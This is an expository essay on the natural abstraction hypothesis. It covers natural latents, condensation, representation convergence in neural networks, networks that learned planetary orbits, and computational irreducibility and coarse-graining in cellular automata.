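Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent once you know the latent Λ, so I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0. If you know the bias of a die, seeing some rolls doesn't help you predict the others. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from X1 alone or from X2 alone, so H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are both zero. In a photograph of a bicycle, you can tell the colour of the frame from any small patch of the frame.

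Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. X1 is always a mediator, because once you know X1, X2 can't tell you anything more about it. But X1 usually isn't redundant, because you usually can't work out all of it from X2. A constant, such as the number 7, is always redundant, but it mediates only if X1 and X2 are independent.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Let p be the probability that R = r given that Λ = λ. Since X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so are f1(X1) and f2(X2), and the probability that both equal r is p². But they are always equal, so this probability is also p. Therefore p² = p, so p is either 0 or 1 for every r, which means that Λ determines R.

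*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* puts the idea in words: a mediator contains essentially all the information that two parts of the data have in common. A redundant variable consists entirely of such common information, so the mediator must contain it. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

This improves on the Telephone Theorem because it applies to two pieces of the world at any distance and bounds the error in the conclusion.

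### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. If so, agents who predict equally well might have nothing in common to talk about. Wentworth and Lorell use their theorem to find out when this can't happen.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and each has a latent that is a mediator, meaning it fully accounts for the connection between X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is natural, it is also redundant, so Bob's latent determines it. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

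Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X1 or X2 as his latent, since each is a mediator, so Alice's must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. This is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee works in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the temperature of a gas together with the position of one of its molecules, he can work out Alice's temperature, but she can't work out the molecule's position. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The guarantee fails if Bob's model leaves part of the connection between X1 and X2 unexplained, as many people's models of the world do.

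### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out one numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is a perfect mediator between the batches, and the median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. The medians can easily differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about six per cent of the time, and Carol can then have up to one bit of uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch. Her average uncertainty over all cases is exactly calculated as 0.058 bits. By Wentworth and Lorell's general formula, the bias therefore determines the median to within 0.12 bits. The formula includes the redundancy error once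 for each batch, but the first batch determines its own median perfectly, so the true limit is 0.058 bits.

Neither the median nor the bias is a good natural latent in this example. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. The bias accounts for all of the shared information, but it has infinitely many digits, and 1,000 flips are enough to estimate only the first one or two.

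Temperature has the same problem in a milder form. Consider two samples of air, each one cubic millimetre, on opposite sides of a bottle in equilibrium. Each contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within two millionths of a degree, so the temperature is very nearly redundant. It is also a mediator, because the molecules collide so chaotically that once you know the temperature, the details of one sample don't help you predict the other.

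Wentworth and Lorell give no error figures for the gas, but we can estimate them. If you round the temperature to a thousandth of a degree, the two pieces almost always give the same value, but they still share about seven bits of information about the digits you dropped. If you keep more digits, you capture those bits, but the pieces start to give different last digits. Rounding to several millionths of a degree is the best compromise, with errors that add up to a little over one bit. If you knew the temperature beforehand only to within a range of 20 degrees, the two pieces would share about 21 bits, so temperature captures nearly all of what they have in common.

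### When no natural latent exists

Many connected variables have no natural latent. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time and match each other 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only quantity you can read with certainty from either coin alone is a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the coins, and its error is 0.53 bits, which is all the information they share. If you use the first coin as the latent, mediation is perfect, but the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so the error is nearly as large.

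Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. Noise that makes every combination of X1 and X2 values possible rules this out, so in practice interesting natural latents are nearly always approximate. Good approximations arise where many small parts all reflect the same quantity. For example, a single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but Wentworth and Lorell expect two batches of 500 rolls to give nearly the same estimate of it.

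Natural latents can also arise over time, when part of a system's state stays fixed while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. In the unlit mixture of hydrogen and oxygen from an earlier section, today's molecular velocities don't help you predict next week's once you know the composition, temperature and volume. An agent that needs natural latents should therefore look for quantities that are either widely copied or slow to change. A small agent can use the correlation between the two coins to make bets, but there is no third variable behind it that two agents would be bound to agree on.

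### A proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker version of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent is a mediator for which either observable is as informative as both together, even if neither fully determines the latent. In a reader's example, the temperature of your bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, looking at the mirror tells you almost as much about the temperature as checking both the mirror and your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The natural latents defined above, which you can work out from either observable alone, are called deterministic. In the bathroom, the deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs.

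Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give better guarantees, so it would be convenient if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair, according to a correction on the post. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reports partial results from his and Gillen's own attempts, including that any latent you can calculate from X1 and X2 together has redundancy errors no larger than H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2).

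In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, developed over about a month with the help of AI models. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic one, where C is the same for all distributions. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell describes it as unfit for human reading, but it also works for a formal version of the conjecture that another researcher had written independently.

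The first value of C was 1,771, which is too large to be of much use. With that value, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.7 bits. A constant latent does at least as well whenever X1 and X2 share no more than 17.7 bits of information. Contributors have since lowered C to 96, which reduces the maximum error in this example to 0.96 bits. C can't be smaller than about 1.95, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation doesn't depend on this guarantee, because it already uses deterministic latents.

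### Which variables, and in what code

Whether a quantity is redundant depends on how you divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of some point. You can tell which side by looking at either particle, so the side is redundant. But you could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. You can then tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant.

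Wentworth replies that local physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world, into small patches of space and time. An evolved animal's senses don't mix the states of five widely separated patches. This is similar to Roberts's point that people are local parts of the universe, and it is a good answer for gears and gases. Jenner was not convinced that it rules out the centre of mass, which seems a reasonable variable. The reply is also less helpful for concepts such as inflation or friendship, which don't correspond to any obvious set of patches. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to separate X1 from X2, so it leaves open how to divide the world.

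Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation a translation takes. Suppose Bob scrambles his concept with a function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. His scrambled version still contains all the information in Alice's, so the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but neither of them could carry it out. People who hope that agents will share abstractions usually mean that translation will be fairly easy. Wentworth agreed that his results didn't cover how agents encode their abstractions and said that this had become his main project.

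### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses the same questions by studying how agents store what they know. Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation*, by contrasting it with compression. You may have to unpack the shortest encoding of a large dataset completely before you can answer a single question about it. Eisenstat asks instead how to arrange the data so that you can answer questions by looking at as little of it as possible.

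Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Suppose everything the clerk needs about fluid mechanics takes 50 pages and everything about population dynamics takes 40. Both totals include the same 20 pages on differential equations. The clerk then has to fetch the following number of pages:

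| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One notebook for each subject | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| A third notebook for differential equations | 50 | 40 | 70 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor, so it doesn't matter which questions are common. The clerk never fetches a page that isn't needed, or the same page twice. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In his mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is measured in bits. He proves that if two people condense the same data nearly perfectly, their latent variables will be nearly equivalent, provided you compare each notebook together with the more general ones the clerk always fetches with it.

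A natural latent is a simple case of condensation. For the two pieces of air, the shared notebook contains the temperature, and each piece has its own notebook for its molecular details. Condensation also works for data with several levels, such as animals grouped into species and families, where a single natural latent for the whole collection would miss most of the structure. But condensation has the same limitation as natural latents. A perfect condensation of the two coins that match 90 per cent of the time would need a shared notebook of 0.53 bits that you could reconstruct from either coin, and no such notebook exists.

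In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski adds that typical questions about condensed data need only small parts of it, which suits an agent that can't think about everything at once. Eisenstat's theorem doesn't show that agents will organise their knowledge like this, and the table shows one reason they might not. For visitors who ask about only one subject at a time, separate notebooks are just as good as shared ones. Demski's version of the desk also doesn't count shelf space. But a small agent has limited storage, and keeping differential equations in their own notebook reduces the total from 90 pages to 70, even if nobody ever asks two questions at once.

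## Whether different agents form the same abstractions

The second claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of agent will settle on much the same summaries. The argument for it is that all agents live in the same world and are short of data, memory and computing power. If a few summaries also require far less of these resources than any others of the same accuracy, agents that need good predictions should end up with those few, whatever the agents are made of.

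Wentworth accepts that an agent can reason without natural abstractions. It can follow the low-level details, which gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation, or it can use a summary that doesn't fit the world and make worse predictions. He expects reasoning that is correct and takes little computation to use natural abstractions, although a particular agent may use only some of them.

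The argument also holds only if agents have a use for the simple summaries and a way to find them. Energy is the standard example of a natural abstraction, yet physicists did not establish its conservation until the 1840s. People had hunted, built and sailed for thousands of years without the concept.

### What a more powerful predictor would gain

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that for some questions even a vastly more capable agent would need the same summary as we do. One such question is how fast a particular molecule in a box of gas that obeys classical mechanics will be moving after a long time. An agent with enough computing power and a precise enough record of the starting state could simulate every collision. An agent with substantially less computing power or precision must use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability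 of each speed and depends only on the molecule's mass and the average energy. For nitrogen at 293 kelvin, it predicts about 470 metres per second, give or take 200.

Extra power adds almost nothing between these two forecasts. Each collision uses up about eight binary digits of the starting record, so an agent that stored a thousand times as many digits as the 32-bit snapshot of the litre of air could follow the molecules for only about half a microsecond. After that, it would again have to use the energy, or something equivalent such as the temperature.

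This supports convergence better than scarcity alone, because the agents don't have to be equally limited. But Soares calls it a "wild hope" that human concepts in general resemble energy in this way, and he admits that trees and windows are much more complicated. A tree's species, its height and the state of its roots each help a little in predicting whether it will fall in the next storm, so agents with different resources may stop at different levels of detail.

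### Grue and real patterns

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that challenges the premise that some summaries are much simpler than others. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first dug up in 2101 will be blue.

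Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2100 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with these two words, green would seem contrived, because its definition would mention the date. A thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

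Green is somewhat easier to detect than grue because the laws of physics stay the same over time. A camera can detect green without a clock, whereas a grue detector also needs to know when someone first examined the object. But a date takes only a few dozen bits, so grue requires little more information than green. Someone who used Goodman's words could also predict every emerald's colour correctly, by expecting those first examined after 2100 to be bleen. Limits on memory and computation therefore rule out Goodman's words less firmly than the convergence argument implies, though in this case a calendar is enough to translate between the two vocabularies.

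In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit, and people can use it to make predictions. One of his examples is the glider in the Game of Life, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Recording a board of a million cells takes a million bits. If the board contains only a glider, 20 bits give its position and 4 more give its shape and direction. Anyone who recognises the glider can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, provided nothing is in the way.

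Dennett's test makes patterns objective, because whether a description saves bits doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the patterns needn't be unique. Dennett allows that two people can bet on different patterns in the same noisy data, make different mistakes and both get rich.

### Goals, senses and scale

A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, although both are at the same temperature. Skin responds to how fast it is losing heat, which matters more to a warm body than the spoon's temperature does. A screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that looks the same to us as the nearly pure yellow of a sodium lamp, although a spectrometer easily distinguishes them. We group these different kinds of light as "yellow" because of the three types of colour-sensitive cell in most human eyes, and an agent with other sensors would have no reason to group them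 together.

An agent's size also affects which abstractions are useful to it. A swimming bacterium that stops pushing comes to rest within less than the width of an atom, because at its size the drag of the water far outweighs inertia. It can therefore ignore its own momentum, even though momentum helps people predict the motion of balls and planets.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these agents use different parts of the same set of natural abstractions. A bacterium that had to predict planets would need momentum, and physicists can use a spoon's temperature and thermal conductivity to calculate how cold it will feel. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim, because agents should then share abstractions only if they predict similar things at a similar scale. That fits Shalizi and Moore's view that once observers choose what to predict, the physics determines what they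 must track.

### Similar representations in neural networks

Researchers can test this with neural networks because they can look inside them. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that vision networks that did better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations closer to those of vision networks, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures.

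The comparison between text and pictures used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The score was the average fraction of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network that were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the language model, based on the captions. The best score was about 0.16, so an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The agreement was far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differed.

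Other measures compare all the similarities between inputs at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the size of a network can inflate such scores. If two networks each assign 1,000 independent random numbers to each of 1,000 pictures, their CKA is about 0.5, although they have nothing in common. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 such pairs, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that one matches well by chance.

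To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. When the original score was the highest across many pairs of layers, they used the highest shuffled score across those pairs too. After this correction, the global convergence reported in earlier work largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

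The result is still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving measures differ from the others in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over many layers can itself remove a global trend, and they consider global convergence an open question.

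*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first defining what counts as the same representation. If any linear transformation is allowed, agreement can be trivial. With 1,000 pictures and at least 1,000 numbers per picture, a linear transformation can usually turn one network's representation into any other. If distances have to match exactly, networks of different designs will generally not count as agreeing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. That description is fair for agreement about neighbours but too strong for any global agreement.

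### What shared human data can explain

Even perfect agreement between these networks would be weak evidence about agents in general, because all of them learned from material that people made. People chose what to photograph, usually from eye level with the interesting object in the middle, and wrote the captions using human concepts. Some vision networks learn without captions, but their pictures still come from human photographers. The networks may agree because they share this source, so agents that learned from different data might not form the same abstractions.

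Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would make the data more varied, and agreement across all of it would be more impressive. But people also designed the instruments that collect this data and decided what was worth recording.

Networks can also form similar representations because their training data contain the same spurious correlations. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, two networks may both represent cows as similar to other grassy scenes without either having a good concept of a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such correlations may explain part of the reported alignment, and that a stronger hypothesis would need to address how networks use their representations in tasks.

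The networks' similar designs are another possible explanation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable numbers. The average CKA was 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for untrained models with random settings. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. It also found that the models' representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

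The comparison with random models is weaker evidence against shared abstractions than it seems. Untrained networks of similar design process the same input in similar ways, so they can resemble each other without containing any useful concepts. Training could reduce this resemblance while adding concepts that the networks share. But the comparison does show that a high similarity score alone is not evidence of a common model of the world.

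Better evidence would come from agents with different bodies, sensors and tasks, trained on data that people haven't sorted into human categories. Data from simulated physics meets at least the last condition.

### A network that learned orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stayed at its last position.

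They then tested whether the network had found Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further on examples of the force and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its new predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on only one of the masses and not on the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when they ran it on the predictions of a simple algorithm that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

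A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass from the planet's motion. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits do carry information about their masses, and again got a wrong law.

However, little in the simulation would lead the network to discover forces. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. The data therefore lacked the slight deviations of real planets, which are evidence of the forces between them. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's law to explain such deviations in the orbit of Uranus.

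Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified a second obstacle in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. The researchers gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training to make them more robust.

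They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and used linear probes, which test how well a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done, when it had a long memory, but calculated something very close to the force when its memory was short. The long-memory network made better long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

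The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. If a planet is at x₁ and then at x₂, its next position after another short interval Δt is approximately

x₃ ≈ 2x₂ − x₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration. A network that sees only x₁ and x₂ can't predict x₃ accurately without calculating a, and for a planet of fixed mass the force is proportional to a. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same strength. With suns of different masses, as in the original study, two positions would not show how strongly the sun pulls.

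Newton's and Kepler's descriptions of an orbit contain the same information. For a planet moving in a plane around a known sun, Newton's method starts from two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. Kepler's uses three numbers for the ellipse and one for the planet's place on it, and anyone who also knows the direction of travel can convert one set into the other. But the two descriptions aren't equally useful for every task. The network of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits well but failed to learn the force from examples, so a network can have the necessary information without having a concept that transfers to new problems.

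Training on text about physics did not reliably solve this either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from mid-2025 the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training had surely included Newton's law of gravity. Newer models may do better, and Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study tested only whether models had succeeded so far. Networks can recover the law with more help, as Pablo Lemos and colleagues showed using thirty years of solar system data and a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

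Vafa and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Several kinds of network tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. Learning the game still helped with other questions, such as which player had more pieces, where one network's accuracy rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

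Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, concludes that "world models are not unique" when the task is narrow, and recommends training on more varied tasks. An agent can predict a single planet's orbit by continuing an ellipse, but this method fails for three stars of similar mass, whose motion is usually chaotic. Newton's law of gravitation covers both cases, as well as tides and thrown stones. An agent has a good reason to learn about forces if it has to predict all of these, but not if it only ever sees perfect ellipses.

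## Simple rules whose outcomes are hard to predict

An agent that knows Kepler's ellipses can work out where a lone planet will be in a thousand years with hardly more arithmetic than it needs for tomorrow, because it doesn't have to calculate the orbits in between. Some laws that are much shorter than Newton's seem to offer no such shortcut. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its exact outcome faster than by running every step.

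The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed this idea in the 1980s after experimenting with the simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are live (1) or dead (0), and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these elementary rules. The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name:

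| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### What is proved about rules 30 and 110

If you start rule 30 with a single live cell, the successive states of that cell begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The sequence looks so random that Wolfram's software Mathematica used it to generate random numbers. Finding the cell's state after a million steps by running the rule takes about half a trillion cell updates. Based on computer experiments, Wolfram conjectures that no drastically quicker method exists, but he has no proof.

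In rule 110, small groups of cells travel across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer can. So no method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) describes rule 110 as the only elementary rule known to be irreducible.

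Even Cook's proof doesn't show that you have to run every step. A table with about a billion entries could list, for every possible row of 30 cells, the state of the middle ten cells ten steps later. You could then use it to run rule 110 ten steps at a time. This works for any cellular automaton, so the definition of irreducibility has to mean that no *drastically* faster method exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that this is somewhat loose. They settle for a weaker definition, in which a rule is irreducible if there is some question about its long-run behaviour that no general method can answer.

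### Short programs that run for a long time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't register any of this difficulty, because it ignores running time. A time-limited version counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, is roughly the running time of the shortest program. Here is how the three measures compare for sequences of a million digits, with a time limit of a few million steps:

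| Sequence | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-limited complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | tiny | tiny | low |
| Coin tosses | about a million bits | about a million bits | low |
| One cell of rule 30 | tiny | probably close to a million bits | high, if there is no shortcut |

Coin tosses have a low depth because their shortest program simply prints them. The entries for rule 30 depend on Wolfram's conjecture.

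In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) says that a good physical law should be concise and its predictions should be easy to calculate. A law is of little use if its predictions take the age of the universe to work out. The two aims can conflict. For example, Lloyd remarks that the more tersely you write Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the harder they are to unpack.

An agent also has to find the law. No program can find the shortest description of every set of data, because it would have to know which candidate programs never finish. If each program has a time limit, an agent can try them in order of length, and the search always ends. But Lloyd points out that this time-limited search problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

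### A universe like a hash function

Wentworth observes that the world could have been much harder to summarize. He imagines a universe that behaves like a cryptographic hash function, in which changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output. A small agent couldn't use that universe's law without first reading the state of the entire world, as with the scrambling law in the section on symmetry and locality.

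A laptop can compute millions of hashes a second, so anyone who has the input can run this universe's law quickly. The obstacle is that an agent would need more memory and more measurements than it could manage to get and store that input. In rule 30 the obstacle is computation, because prediction takes a lot of it even for an agent that knows the whole starting row.

Cryptographers define a pseudorandom generator as a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer sequence, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.) An equivalent requirement is that no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. In practice, programmers often produce the sequence by encrypting the numbers 1,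 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the seed by trying every possible seed, then predict the rest of the sequence. But there are about 10^77 possible seeds, and a machine that tested 10^18 of them each second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

A world with this generator as its law and the seed as its initial condition would be extremely compressible, because its history could be described by little more than the program and the seed. The program would run fast, so even the world's time-limited complexity would be low. But a small agent that saw only the output still couldn't predict the next bit. Both measures count the length of a description but not the work needed to find it. This world is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every compressible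 world is comprehensible.

The counterexample depends on an unproved assumption. Pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a popular candidate because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Individual candidates can also fail. In 1991, Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that a personal computer could recover seeds of a few hundred bits from the output of Wolfram's rule 30 generator.

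### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure a limited observer can find in data. Their observer may use only programs that run within a time limit. Each program P assigns a probability P(x) to every possible dataset x, and the observer can then encode x in about log₂ 1/P(x) bits. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(x)

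where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the length of this best program, and time-bounded entropy as the second term. Epiplexity therefore measures the patterns worth learning, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks like noise.

A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy, because the best program assigns every sequence the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any efficient observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy as coin tosses. In the example above, the output's ordinary entropy would be only 256 bits, since the seed determines the whole output.

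They also trained neural networks, of the type used for language, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The networks learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, almost at once. On rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a lot of the structure. On rule 30, they made no progress. This failure reflects these networks and how they were trained, because a program of a few lines can compute the right answer with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates.

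A second experiment is closer to the situation of a small agent, which never sees everything. The researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row. The networks eventually predicted as well as the missing information allowed, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as you would expect if they were trying all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

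Greater computing power can also make an observer's model simpler. When networks had too little computing power to run rule 54 step by step, their epiplexity rose as they trained. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning which moving patterns the rule produces and what happens when the patterns collide. With enough computing power, a network that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better and its epiplexity dropped, probably because it had found the rule itself. A weak agent may therefore need concepts that a strong one can do without, which complicates the hypothesis that different agents will share abstractions. The researchers expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

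### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this explains why complex systems are hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that physicists rarely want the exact outcome. They asked whether a complicated automaton can have a simple summary whose future can be predicted from the summary alone.

Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and uses a map P to replace each block with a single symbol. Rule A coarse-grains to rule B if, for every starting row s,

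P(A^N(s)) = B(P(s))

where A^N(s) is the row after N steps of rule A. In other words, running the detailed rule for N steps and then summarising gives the same row as summarising first and running B for one step. This commutation condition is a strict form of the earlier test of a good macrostate, because it allows no errors and no exceptions. An agent that cares only about the summary can discard the original row and run B, which has one Nth as many cells and takes one Nth as many steps.

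Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such maps for all 256 elementary rules. There are 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every block of four cells, and over four billion for blocks of five, so they could try every two-symbol map only for blocks of up to four cells. They also looked for maps with more symbols, which merge a few blocks and keep the rest distinct. In total, they found coarse-grainings for 240 of the rules, including many that look random.

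Rule 146 is one of the random-looking rules. It makes a cell live if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. Checking the possibilities shows that three adjacent live cells can come only from five adjacent live cells one step earlier, which must have come from seven, and those from nine. So if we divide the cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 if all its cells are live and 0 otherwise, a block will be 1 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are 1 now. This is rule 128, under which every run of 1s shrinks from both ends.

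The summary is always right even though it leaves out details that affect the rest of the row. In rule 146, changing a few cells inside a block can cause differences that spread without limit, but if the block's symbol stays the same, so do all later symbols. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish this case from merging blocks whose differences eventually disappear.

### How much the summaries say

The summary of rule 146 gives very little information about a typical row. If each cell starts out live or dead at random, one block in eight is entirely live. After three steps the fraction is one in 512, because nine cells must all have been live at the start, and after six steps it is one in 32,768. From then on, an agent using rule 128 would almost always predict that a block is not entirely live, which it could have guessed without the rule.

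The coarse-graining of rule 110 is even less informative. No row can produce the pattern 01010 under this rule, so the pattern can occur only at the start. If you write 1 for a block of five cells with this pattern and 0 for every other block, all the symbols are 0 after the first step. Rule 110 therefore coarse-grains to rule 0, which sets every cell to 0. The summary satisfies the commutation condition, but it predicts only that a pattern the rule can't produce won't appear. In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that people might call this example trivial.

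They found other coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep nearly all the detail. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks without affecting the long-run behaviour, but an agent would still need 11.5 bits per block instead of 12.

Rule 184 gives a more useful result. It is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Recording only the number of cars in each block of two cells (zero, one or two) gives a three-symbol automaton that shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where there are jams.

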